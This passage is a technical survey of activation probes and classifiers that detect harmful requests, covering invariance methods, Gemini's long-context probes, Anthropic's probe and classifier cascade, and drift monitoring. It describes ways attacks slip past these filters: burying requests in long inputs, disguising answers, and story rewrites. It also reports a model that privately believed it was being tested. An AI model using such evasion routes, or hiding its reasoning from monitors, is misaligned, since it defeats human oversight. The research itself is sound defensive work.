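$$p\cdot\mu_e=k\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every training environment } e$$

This gives one equation per environment, and $p$ has $d_e$ adjustable entries. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, a solution exists whenever the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. The combined feature $p\cdot z_e$ then has the same best weight, $2k$, in every training environment. Keeping it improves the objective because it satisfies the constraint and lowers the training loss. In a new environment the equation generally does not hold, and the feature's correlation with the label may even reverse.

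Leaving out one of Fomin's 17 datasets leaves 16 for training. The guarantee would then hold only if the dataset-specific features spanned at most 15 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. Nobody has measured the true number, but topic, format, length, language and phrasing could easily account for more. The model also assumes that harm is equally common in every environment. In a dataset with only malicious prompts, the best classifier flags everything, so the constraint doesn't help choose features.

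Adding datasets may not help if the features mix in a nonlinear way, as they can in a neural network. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but fails elsewhere. They draw a ball around the mean of each training environment, large enough to hold almost all its examples. The predictor uses only stable features inside these balls but, like an ordinarily trained one, uses every feature outside them.

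In high dimensions, this predictor is almost impossible to detect. With 1,000 environment-specific features, a ball centered on a training environment's mean, with a radius 22 percent larger than the typical distance from that mean, leaves out fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so the penalty is nearly zero. But if a new environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly all of its examples fall outside the balls. If the relation between the environment-specific features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong more than 97 percent of the time. Preventing this failure requires training environments that nearly cover the possible new ones, and with those, ordinary training would do about as well.

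The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, since the predictor has to recognise which environment an input comes from. Prompt datasets seem to meet that condition, since a classifier easily identified which dataset a prompt came from.

### An invariant rule can still be the wrong one

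Kamath and colleagues found two further problems, both in examples small enough to calculate exactly. One is in the practical version of the method, where Arjovsky and colleagues kept the penalty simple by reducing the classifier to a single number that multiplies the output of $\varphi$. The penalty then measures only whether scaling all predictions up or down would lower the loss, so a rule can avoid the penalty by being overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others.

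In this example, the first feature is wrong 10 percent of the time everywhere. The second is wrong 20 and 25 percent of the time in training and 90 percent in the test. The table shows the loss, which is 0.5 for a rule that always predicts 0.

| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization, exact | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
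| Invariant risk minimization, practical form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact method worked as intended. The practical form relied on the unstable feature more than ordinary training did. Adding more training environments would not change this, however many were added, if the feature was wrong less than 28 percent of the time in each. When the researchers trained neural networks on an image version of the problem, the practical form performed about the same as ordinary training, so its disadvantage was smaller than the calculation predicts.

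The other problem affects even the exact method. A cue can have a constant meaning and still become useless because it stops appearing. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each take the value −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means that the cue is absent. Both have the same relation to the label in every environment, so a rule based on either is truly invariant. The loss of the first rule is always 0.47. The loss of the second is

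$$0.47+0.09\,\theta_e$$

where $\theta_e$ determines how often the second cue is absent, namely in a share $\tfrac13+2\theta_e$ of cases. With $\theta_e=-0.1$ in training, the cue is absent 13 percent of the time and the second rule has the lower loss, 0.461, so the method chooses it. With $\theta_e=0.3$ in a new environment, the cue is absent 93 percent of the time and the loss is 0.497, barely better than no prediction.

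Explicitly violent wording could be such a cue for a safety probe. It might indicate harm equally well in every training dataset but be missing from an attack whose author avoided it. Comparing the training datasets would not reveal this risk, because the relation between the cue and harm would be constant across them.

Requiring exact invariance can also easily fail when data is limited. In another example with three environments, small changes in the error rates, such as 24.5 or 25.5 percent instead of 25, led the strict version of the practical method to predict 0 for everything. A weaker penalty avoids this but lets the model rely somewhat on unstable features again, and there is no established way to choose the penalty's weight.

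### Training the features to hide their source

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove the information about the source instead. A second classifier $c$ learns to name the dataset from the features, while the features change to make that task harder:

$$\min_{\varphi,\beta}\ \max_{c}\ \big[L_{\text{harm}}(\varphi,\beta)-\gamma\,L_{\text{dataset}}(\varphi,c)\big]$$

The first loss measures errors in predicting harm, and the second measures errors in predicting the source dataset. The weight $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between predicting harm accurately and hiding the source dataset. If the method succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in every dataset.

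This aim differs from that of invariant risk minimization, which allows the mix of features to vary as long as their relation to the label stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound implies that it also forces errors when datasets have different rates of harm. Fomin's data are the extreme case because each dataset is either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. If the features of a malicious dataset and a harmless one had the same distribution, a detector's miss rate on the first and its false positive rate on the second would add up to 1, which is no better than guessing.

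A developer using such datasets therefore has to stop the adversarial part well short of success. Aligning each class separately avoids the conflict but needs examples of each class from more than one dataset.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

The theory shows that these methods can fail, but they might still help on real data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the best-known test. It uses seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and trains on all but one domain at a time, which it keeps for testing. The researchers compared nine methods on equal terms, with 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

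Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy on the unseen domains when the researchers used held-out data from the training domains to choose settings. Invariant risk minimization averaged 66.0 percent and domain-adversarial training 66.4 percent. The best method, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 67.2 percent. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose settings.

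The choice of settings mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of digits in which colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test. Invariant risk minimization was designed for this kind of problem. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using labelled examples from the test domain, it reached 70.2 percent accuracy, compared with 58.5 percent for ordinary training. When they chose settings using the training domains, both methods scored about 52 percent. Invariant risk minimization could find the stable feature, but the right settings could not be identified from the training data, which is all a developer has when facing an unknown attack.

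Later tests mostly agree. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes similar results on WILDS, a benchmark of natural changes in data, and in federated learning, where the data stay on separate machines. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averaged 59.8 percent on four of the DomainBed collections, while invariant risk minimization and domain-adversarial training both averaged 52.2 percent. In the original study, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization differed by less than two points on the same four collections, so much of the larger gap probably comes from how each team ran the methods. The best newer method listed for the same network reached 61.9 percent, which ordinary training matched when it used a different network.

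Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar test with combinations of video, sound, text and sensor data, training 7,402 networks. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That description fits judging sentiment, where the best special method gained one point, better than diagnosing motor faults, where the best one gained 8.3 points, from 69.9 to 78.2 percent. A network trained on the target domain reached 99.9 percent on the motor task. The rankings also changed between tasks, and one of the strongest methods for recognising actions came last at diagnosing motor faults.

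In that study, a form of domain-adversarial training had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons with several source domains, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. Hiding the source domain can evidently help a little when the classes are reasonably balanced across domains.

Most of these tests retrain the whole network, whereas a probe uses activations that stay fixed. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tests both setups. When the network was fixed, its new method beat ordinary training by an average of at least 2.1 points on each of three image collections. When the whole network was trained, the new method, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization all scored about 95 percent in the one test domain reported. Methods that seek what stays constant may therefore help probes more than the DomainBed results suggest, though prompts could behave differently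 from images.

### Seven remedies on prompt data

Fomin tried seven remedies on malicious prompts, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the average change on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
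| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting 22 unstable autoencoder features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap on Llama, but that gap is in AUROC, while the changes seem to be in accuracy, and the largest improvement comes from another model. It is fairer to compare them with the accuracy lost on individual datasets, which was 1 to 25 points on Llama. The remedies' effects still look small by that comparison.

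Replacing raw activations with autoencoder features affected accuracy on left-out datasets more than any remedy did. It raised accuracy from 68.3 to 76.2 percent on Gemma but lowered it from 81.8 to 74.5 percent on Llama, so it is not a dependable fix either.

In the most informative experiment, Fomin found the 16 main directions in the weights of the classifier that identifies datasets, and deleted them from every activation before training the probe. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. As a control, Fomin deleted 16 random directions instead and repeated this ten times. Random deletion changed accuracy by −0.02 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the 1.75-point loss did not come from having fewer dimensions.

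If the dataset directions had carried only misleading information, removing them should have helped. The loss suggests that they also carried some of the evidence of harm. Fomin measured the overlap directly by calculating how much of the original probe's weight vector $w$ lies in the space of the 16 directions. If $P$ projects a vector onto that space, the share is

$$s=\frac{\|Pw\|^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

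It was 9.2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for random directions.

A simple calculation shows that an overlap of this size could cause roughly the loss Fomin observed. The calculation assumes that scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, that the probe starts at 81.8 percent accuracy (Fomin's average on Llama), that $w$ is also the direction that best separates the classes, and that the noise is equal in all directions. Deleting a share $s$ then shrinks the gap between the class means by a factor of $\sqrt{1-s}$. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points for $s=0.092$ and by 0.05 points for $s=0.004$, compared with observed losses of 1.75 and 0.02.

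Some of the benchmark's datasets are entirely harmless and others entirely malicious, so the directions that identify datasets are likely to overlap with those that indicate harm. Subtracting the average activation of the harmless datasets from that of the malicious ones gives a direction that helps to identify datasets and is also a crude harm direction. A method that removes everything that differs between the datasets must remove this direction too. Mixed datasets with the same rate of harm would avoid this particular conflict, and researchers would need such a benchmark to measure how much overlap remains in the activations themselves.

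The average also hides large gains and losses. Removing the 16 directions raised detection by 21.4 points on a set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. A developer could not have known in advance whether removing them would help or hurt on a given dataset.

Fomin cautions that the overlap is a correlation and does not prove that the model's processing links the two signals. The tuning was also limited. Domain-adversarial training raised accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowered it by 9 on another. Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results across runs, but does not rule out that such settings exist. The seven remedies did not include invariant risk minimization, so its performance on these prompts is unknown.

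### Choosing the features that transfer

Another approach keeps ordinary training but restricts the probe to features that are likely to transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using probes that detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B's answers. They trained on role-play scenarios and tested on three other datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm insider trading, 0.706 on reports about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

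The researchers then reduced the training activations to their 100 main directions of variation, called principal components. Probes trained on the target data using only these components reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the components contained the information, but the source probe had weighted the wrong ones.

To see how well a source-trained probe could perform, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the result on labelled target examples. They fitted the weights only on source data. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. So a boundary that works in both contexts existed, but they needed target labels to find it, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation. The components that the source probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation.

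To replace those labels, the researchers next showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. They asked it to describe the difference and rate how well that difference would carry over to new situations. Keeping only the 19 highest-rated components raised AUROC on the reports to 0.881, which closed 78 percent of the gap to the version that used target labels. On sandbagging, AUROC reached only 0.662, closing 25 percent of the gap. Unlike ordinary training or an invariance penalty, the method uses outside knowledge about which differences are superficial. The evidence so far covers one model and one source dataset, and concerns deception rather than harmful requests.

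*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) derives a few directions from the activations of a model playing harmless and harmful characters, then trains probes for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on those directions. These probes transferred better between datasets than probes trained on raw activations.

The classification instruction that David and Fomin add after the user's message changes the activations instead of selecting among them. On Gemma, it raised AUROC on a source left out of training from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen gained less, having already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without it. An added instruction also helped probes that combine many tokens, improving how well they ranked examples from left-out datasets in 110 of 120 comparisons. With probes that read one token, a request to classify did better than a neutral request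 to read carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons.

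## Long and multi-turn inputs in a deployed system: the Gemini probes

Fomin's probes read the activation of a single token in each prompt. A deployed model also receives whole code repositories and long conversations, and the harmful part may be a few lines anywhere in them. A probe for these inputs must read many tokens and combine their scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without any long inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Their findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs on Gemini.

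### Short inputs in training, long ones in the test

The probes read one layer, halfway through the model. The training data included 1,928 short attacks and 1,206 ordinary harmless requests, but only 41 multi-turn attacks.

The team made long test inputs by placing a short request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious. The harmless conversations used for comparison discuss security but never become malicious.

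| Data | Training | Validation | Test | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes | 50 |
| Harmless short security questions | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Long harmless coding requests | no | no | yes | 50 |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes | 5 |
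| Long attacks | no | no | yes | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes | 5 |

If $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the overall error is

$$E=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Attacks are rare in real traffic, so the team wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary requests. They weighted one percentage point of false alarms on these requests as heavily as ten points of missed attacks.

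For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points. They chose the best probe and its threshold using the validation data, which contained only short inputs.

### From token scores to one verdict

The simplest probe gives each token a score $z_j=w\cdot a_j$ and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j$$

A linear probe can also use a moving average, which gives the most weight to the latest tokens, and keep its highest value:

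$$m_j=\tfrac12 z_j+\tfrac12 m_{j-1},\qquad f_{\text{moving}}=\max_j m_j$$

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. A small neural network turns each activation into a shorter vector $y_j$. One learned vector, $v$, then gives the token's score and another, $q$, gives its weight:

$$f_{\text{attention}}=\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

The full probe adds up several of these terms, each with its own $q$ and $v$. Kramár and colleagues also tried a hard maximum, which keeps only the highest token score, and a rolling version, which computes the attention average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

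$$f_{\text{max}}=\max_j\, v\cdot y_j,\qquad f_{\text{rolling}}=\max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that every harmful token scores 4, every harmless one scores −2, and the threshold is 0. A harmful passage of 50 tokens with 10 harmless tokens around it has an average of 3, so the probe flags it. If 99,950 harmless tokens surround the same passage, the average is

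$$\frac{50\times4+99{,}950\times(-2)}{100{,}000}=-1.997$$

and the probe misses it. The moving average reaches 1 at the first harmful token and 3.8 at the fifth, whatever the length of the input.

Attention helps, but it may not help enough in a long prompt. Suppose each harmful token gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful tokens then have nearly all the weight in the short prompt but only 6.9 percent in the long one, where the score is −1.6. To reach the threshold in the long prompt, each harmful token would need about 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, and twice that if the input were twice as long.

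Taking a maximum has a drawback when harmless inputs are long. Suppose one stray token in 100,000 scores 6 and gets no extra weight.

| Rule | Short attack | Same attack in a long input | Long harmless input with a stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Moving average, highest value | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Hard maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Rolling windows | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.2 |

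Only the rolling rule is right in all three columns, because nine harmless neighbours outweigh the stray token. If the stray token also had 148 times the usual weight, the rolling score would be 5.5 and the probe would raise a false alarm.

### How much of the failure comes from pooling

The results on Gemini follow this pattern for long inputs but not for conversations. The table gives percentages.

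| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention in training, hard maximum in use | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| Rolling windows (selected probe) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
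| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The two linear probes in the table were trained with the same method but combine the token scores differently. The team chose a threshold and a random starting point for each probe separately, so those choices may also contribute to the difference in their results. A useful summary of performance is the percentage of attacks caught minus the percentage of harmless inputs flagged, which is 0 for random flagging and 100 for a perfect detector.

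For long inputs, replacing the mean with the moving average raises this difference from 0.4 to 85 points. The direction learned from short prompts still picked out the harmful passage, but averaging over the whole input had hidden the signal. Most of the failure on long inputs therefore came from pooling, and part of the rest came from the threshold. When the team repeated the analysis with a lower weight on missed attacks, which favours stricter thresholds, the moving-average probe flagged 4.2 percent of long harmless inputs and missed 4.8 percent of attacks, a difference of 91 points.

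On conversations, by contrast, the moving average lowers the difference from 28 to 19 points. It catches more attacks only because it flags far more conversations overall, including harmless ones. The stricter weighting barely helps, since the probe then misses 13.1 percent of attacks and still flags 67.2 percent of harmless conversations, a difference of 20 points. If the problem were an offset in the scores, there would have been more room for improvement. The token scores themselves seem to separate malicious conversations poorly from harmless ones about security, which suggests that the problem is the boundary.

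The attention probes support this reading. Switching from ordinary attention to rolling windows raises the difference on long inputs from 12 points to 96, but on conversations only from 61 to 62. The large gain on conversations comes from replacing the linear probe with an attention probe. That adds both a curved boundary and learned weights, so the results don't show which of the two helped.

These inferences rest on one threshold per setting, because the study gives no AUROC for the Gemini tests. The conversation figures also come from small samples. The reported percentages are consistent with the moving-average probe flagging 46 of 61 harmless conversations. Its true false-positive rate could be about 63 to 84 percent, which is far too high for use even at the low end.

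Plain attention has no such weakness when the test data resemble the training data. On ordinary classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B, its median AUROC was 0.983, and no other design scored higher. A developer who compared pooling rules only on such data could easily choose one that fails on long inputs.

### Long training data and a language model for uncertain cases

Adding long inputs to the training data also solved the long-input problem, reducing the share of long attacks the attention probe missed from 87.9 percent to 1.3 percent. But activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling probe did almost as well on long inputs without this cost. Neither approach solved the problem with conversations, where the attention probe trained on long inputs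 still missed 29.3 percent of attacks.

More multi-turn training data might help, since 41 examples are very few for a kind of attack that can develop in many ways. The study did not test how well a probe refitted on hundreds of conversations would work.

The team also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of hard maximum on its own. The best design had slightly lower overall error than the selected probe (2.53 versus 2.64 percent). But the search used some long inputs to score its candidates, so the design's success on long inputs is weaker evidence of generalisation from short ones.

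Another remedy is to let a language model decide the uncertain cases. This arrangement, called a cascade, uses two thresholds on the probe's score $f$:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & f\le\tau_1\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \tau_1<f<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & f\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

Sending about 8 percent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that a cascade saves money is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

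A cascade can correct the probe's errors only on inputs that score between its thresholds. If a new kind of attack scores well below $\tau_1$, the language model never receives it. Flash also makes errors on conversations, missing 13.5 percent of the attacks and flagging 19.7 percent of the harmless conversations. The study reports only the cascade's overall error, so its effect on conversations is unknown.

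Whether a probe alone can match a language model depends on how much false alarms count relative to missed attacks. Under the main error weighting, Flash had an overall error of 2.04 percent and the selected probe 2.64 percent. When missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the probe had the lower error, at 0.88 percent compared with 1.32 percent for Flash.

### What the Gemini team left unsolved

Kramár and colleagues say that their probes don't fully solve multi-turn attacks or jailbreaks. The selected probe missed 2.4 percent of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 42.5 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 20.7 percent of the rewritten attacks. Such attacks took little effort to produce. In early experiments, an attacker that learned from its failures over ten rounds did no better than one that repeated the first round ten times. The researchers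 also compared the answers with those of a Gemini model without safety training, to check that the rewriting had not made the requests harmless.

The team suspects that labeling mistakes explain some of the errors, but not most. Their probes are applied only to the user's messages, so they cannot detect harm that first becomes clear in the model's answer.

### Anthropic's probe on the whole exchange

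Anthropic's system also checks the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used two language models as filters, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around these filters. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

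They therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that a classifier fitted on single exchanges scored harmful answers as less harmful when there was more history. Here the history helped, because it showed what the disguised words meant. The exchange classifier was also a language model, which can use the history in ways that a small classifier on a few activations can't.

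To save money, Cunningham and colleagues then added a linear probe that reads all layers of the protected model at every token. During training, they averaged the token scores over the latest 16 tokens. In use, the probe takes a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number from token to token. If $\bar z_t$ is the average ending at token $t$, $y$ the label of the whole exchange and $\ell$ the usual logistic loss, the training loss is

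$$L=\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

The weights $\omega_t$ help because a harmful exchange may have a long, harmless opening. With equal weights, the same opening would count as harmful in one training example and harmless in another, and the probe would learn to give it an intermediate score. With these weights, a stretch scoring −4 counts only 0.03 percent as much as one scoring 4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in training loss. In a harmless exchange, a short burst of high scores gets most of the weight, so training lowers those scores.

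This may explain why the moving-average probe on Gemini raised so many false alarms. The team trained it to have a low average on harmless inputs but then used its highest value, so training did little to prevent short runs of high values. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe let through the most attacks when they left out both the averaging and the weights, and the fewest when they used both. They set every version's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of the real conversations in WildChat.

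When the probe used all layers, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded in a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the system. That nearly matched a filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The team cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens and reported no separate results for multi-turn conversations. The test therefore provides little evidence about the dilution that made the averaged probe fail on Gemini, where inputs were about 45 times as long.

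The probe and the language model also made fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores those exchanges, and the decision uses a weighted sum of both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

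On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. It needed 3.5 percent as much computing power as the team's version of the original two filters. The probe never blocks an exchange without the second classifier, so its false alarms don't reach users. An attack that scores low on the probe still gets through, as in the Gemini cascade.

The team's main evidence of robustness comes from bounty programmes, which counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew substantially detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. Participants found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the two filters, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. No attack on the final system drew answers to all eight questions. The difference is encouraging but rests on very few discoveries. If the final system were as weak as the original,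 participants would still find at most one serious weakness about 12 percent of the time. No attack in an intermediate version's bounty programme drew answers to all eight questions either, but experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks that worked on every question.

### Noticing a change after deployment

A bounty programme tests a boundary against new attacks before or between releases. During use, labels are scarce, and a developer cannot tell from the flag rate alone how many attacks got through. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether a developer could at least notice that the scores had changed. The four classifiers in the study read text, not activations, but the method needs only their scores.

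It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample. Let $F_{\text{now}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the shares of scores at or below $x$ in the two samples. The monitor computes

$$D=\max_x\big|F_{\text{now}}(x)-F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big|$$

and raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds a limit set on harmless traffic. The monitor detected 86.8 percent of changes without a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With windows of 100, it took about 40 prompts on average.

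However, each stream changed drastically, from 500 harmless prompts to 300 mostly harmful ones, so the monitor may have responded to the harmful prompts even if the classifier worked as well as before. In real use, attacks are far rarer. One attack among 100 prompts can change $D$ by at most 0.01, while two samples of 100 prompts from identical traffic differ by about 0.19 or more 5% of the time. The monitor could therefore detect a broad change in what people send but would miss a few skilled attackers. On more varied harmless traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong used representative examples to reset the alarm limit.

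The study also included harmful passages in long texts, but its software kept only the first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, the classifiers received only the harmless text around the passage. Those results therefore provide no evidence about long-context attacks.

Resetting the decision rule after an alarm was harder than raising the alarm. The method gives more weight to stored examples that resemble the new traffic. It estimates the resemblance with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones by the classifier's internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly. Every stored example then received the same minimum weight, so the adjustment contained no information about the new traffic, and the method gave no warning that it had failed. Domain adaptation theory has a corresponding problem,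 in which the divergence between easily distinguished contexts is too large to be useful.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers reduced the problem. On a collection of public jailbreaks, the method's set of possible labels included the right one more often, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. This success is limited because all the stored examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful.

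### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

Anthropic is also developing monitors that read activations for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this work has become more urgent because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and concludes that activation monitors need to be improved and evaluated as well as deployed.

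*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two language models to translate activations into words. One writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The method needs no labelled examples of harm, so it avoids fitting a boundary to one set of contexts. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the description to be true. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team checked these descriptions with other methods.

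## Changes that a fixed direction survives

Replacing the model itself seems to do little damage to a fixed safety direction. Developers often start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further to make several successors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Marios Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, in this case by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

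Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts as well as the 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. Both kinds use the same alarming words, so a probe can't tell them apart by recognising those words alone. Each test left out one kind of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart. The table gives the angle by which the safety direction turned and the AUROC of the frozen and refitted probes.

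| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled: angle | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Chat: angle | Chat: frozen | Chat: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

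The frozen probe's score fell by at most 0.011 and sometimes rose. One reason is that the successors were easier to classify, since the refitted probe beat the base model's score in all eight cases. The change in the frozen probe's score therefore understates how much is lost by not refitting. On the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, for example, the frozen probe gained 0.027, but a refitted one gained 0.052.

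The margins of error are consistent with an AUROC loss of about 0.045 on one distilled model, and they are too narrow because the tests share most of their training data. A large loss is less likely given the results on a second set of prompts from OR-Bench, where the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

Distillation rotated the safety direction and 38 other directions by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. Tsatsos computed the other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

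### Why a turn of 35 degrees leaves 82 percent of the separation

Suppose that the two class means in the successor are a distance $\delta$ apart, and that activations vary around each mean with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $w$ be the old probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\theta$ its angle to the line between the new means. The gap between the means along $w$ is then $\delta\cos\theta$. The spread along $w$ is still $\sigma$, because the noise is equal in all directions:

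$$\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot a)=w^\top(\sigma^2 I)\,w=\sigma^2$$

The class separation $d$ is the gap divided by the spread, so

$$d_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{\sigma}=\cos\theta\; d_{\text{refitted}}$$

At 35 degrees the cosine is 0.82. The rest of the movement is at a right angle to $w$ and does not affect the old probe's score.

If the scores are normally distributed, a separation of $d$ gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. The refitted probe on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of 2.09. A frozen probe that kept 82 percent of that separation, or 1.71, would have an AUROC of 0.886. The frozen probe's actual AUROC was 0.897.

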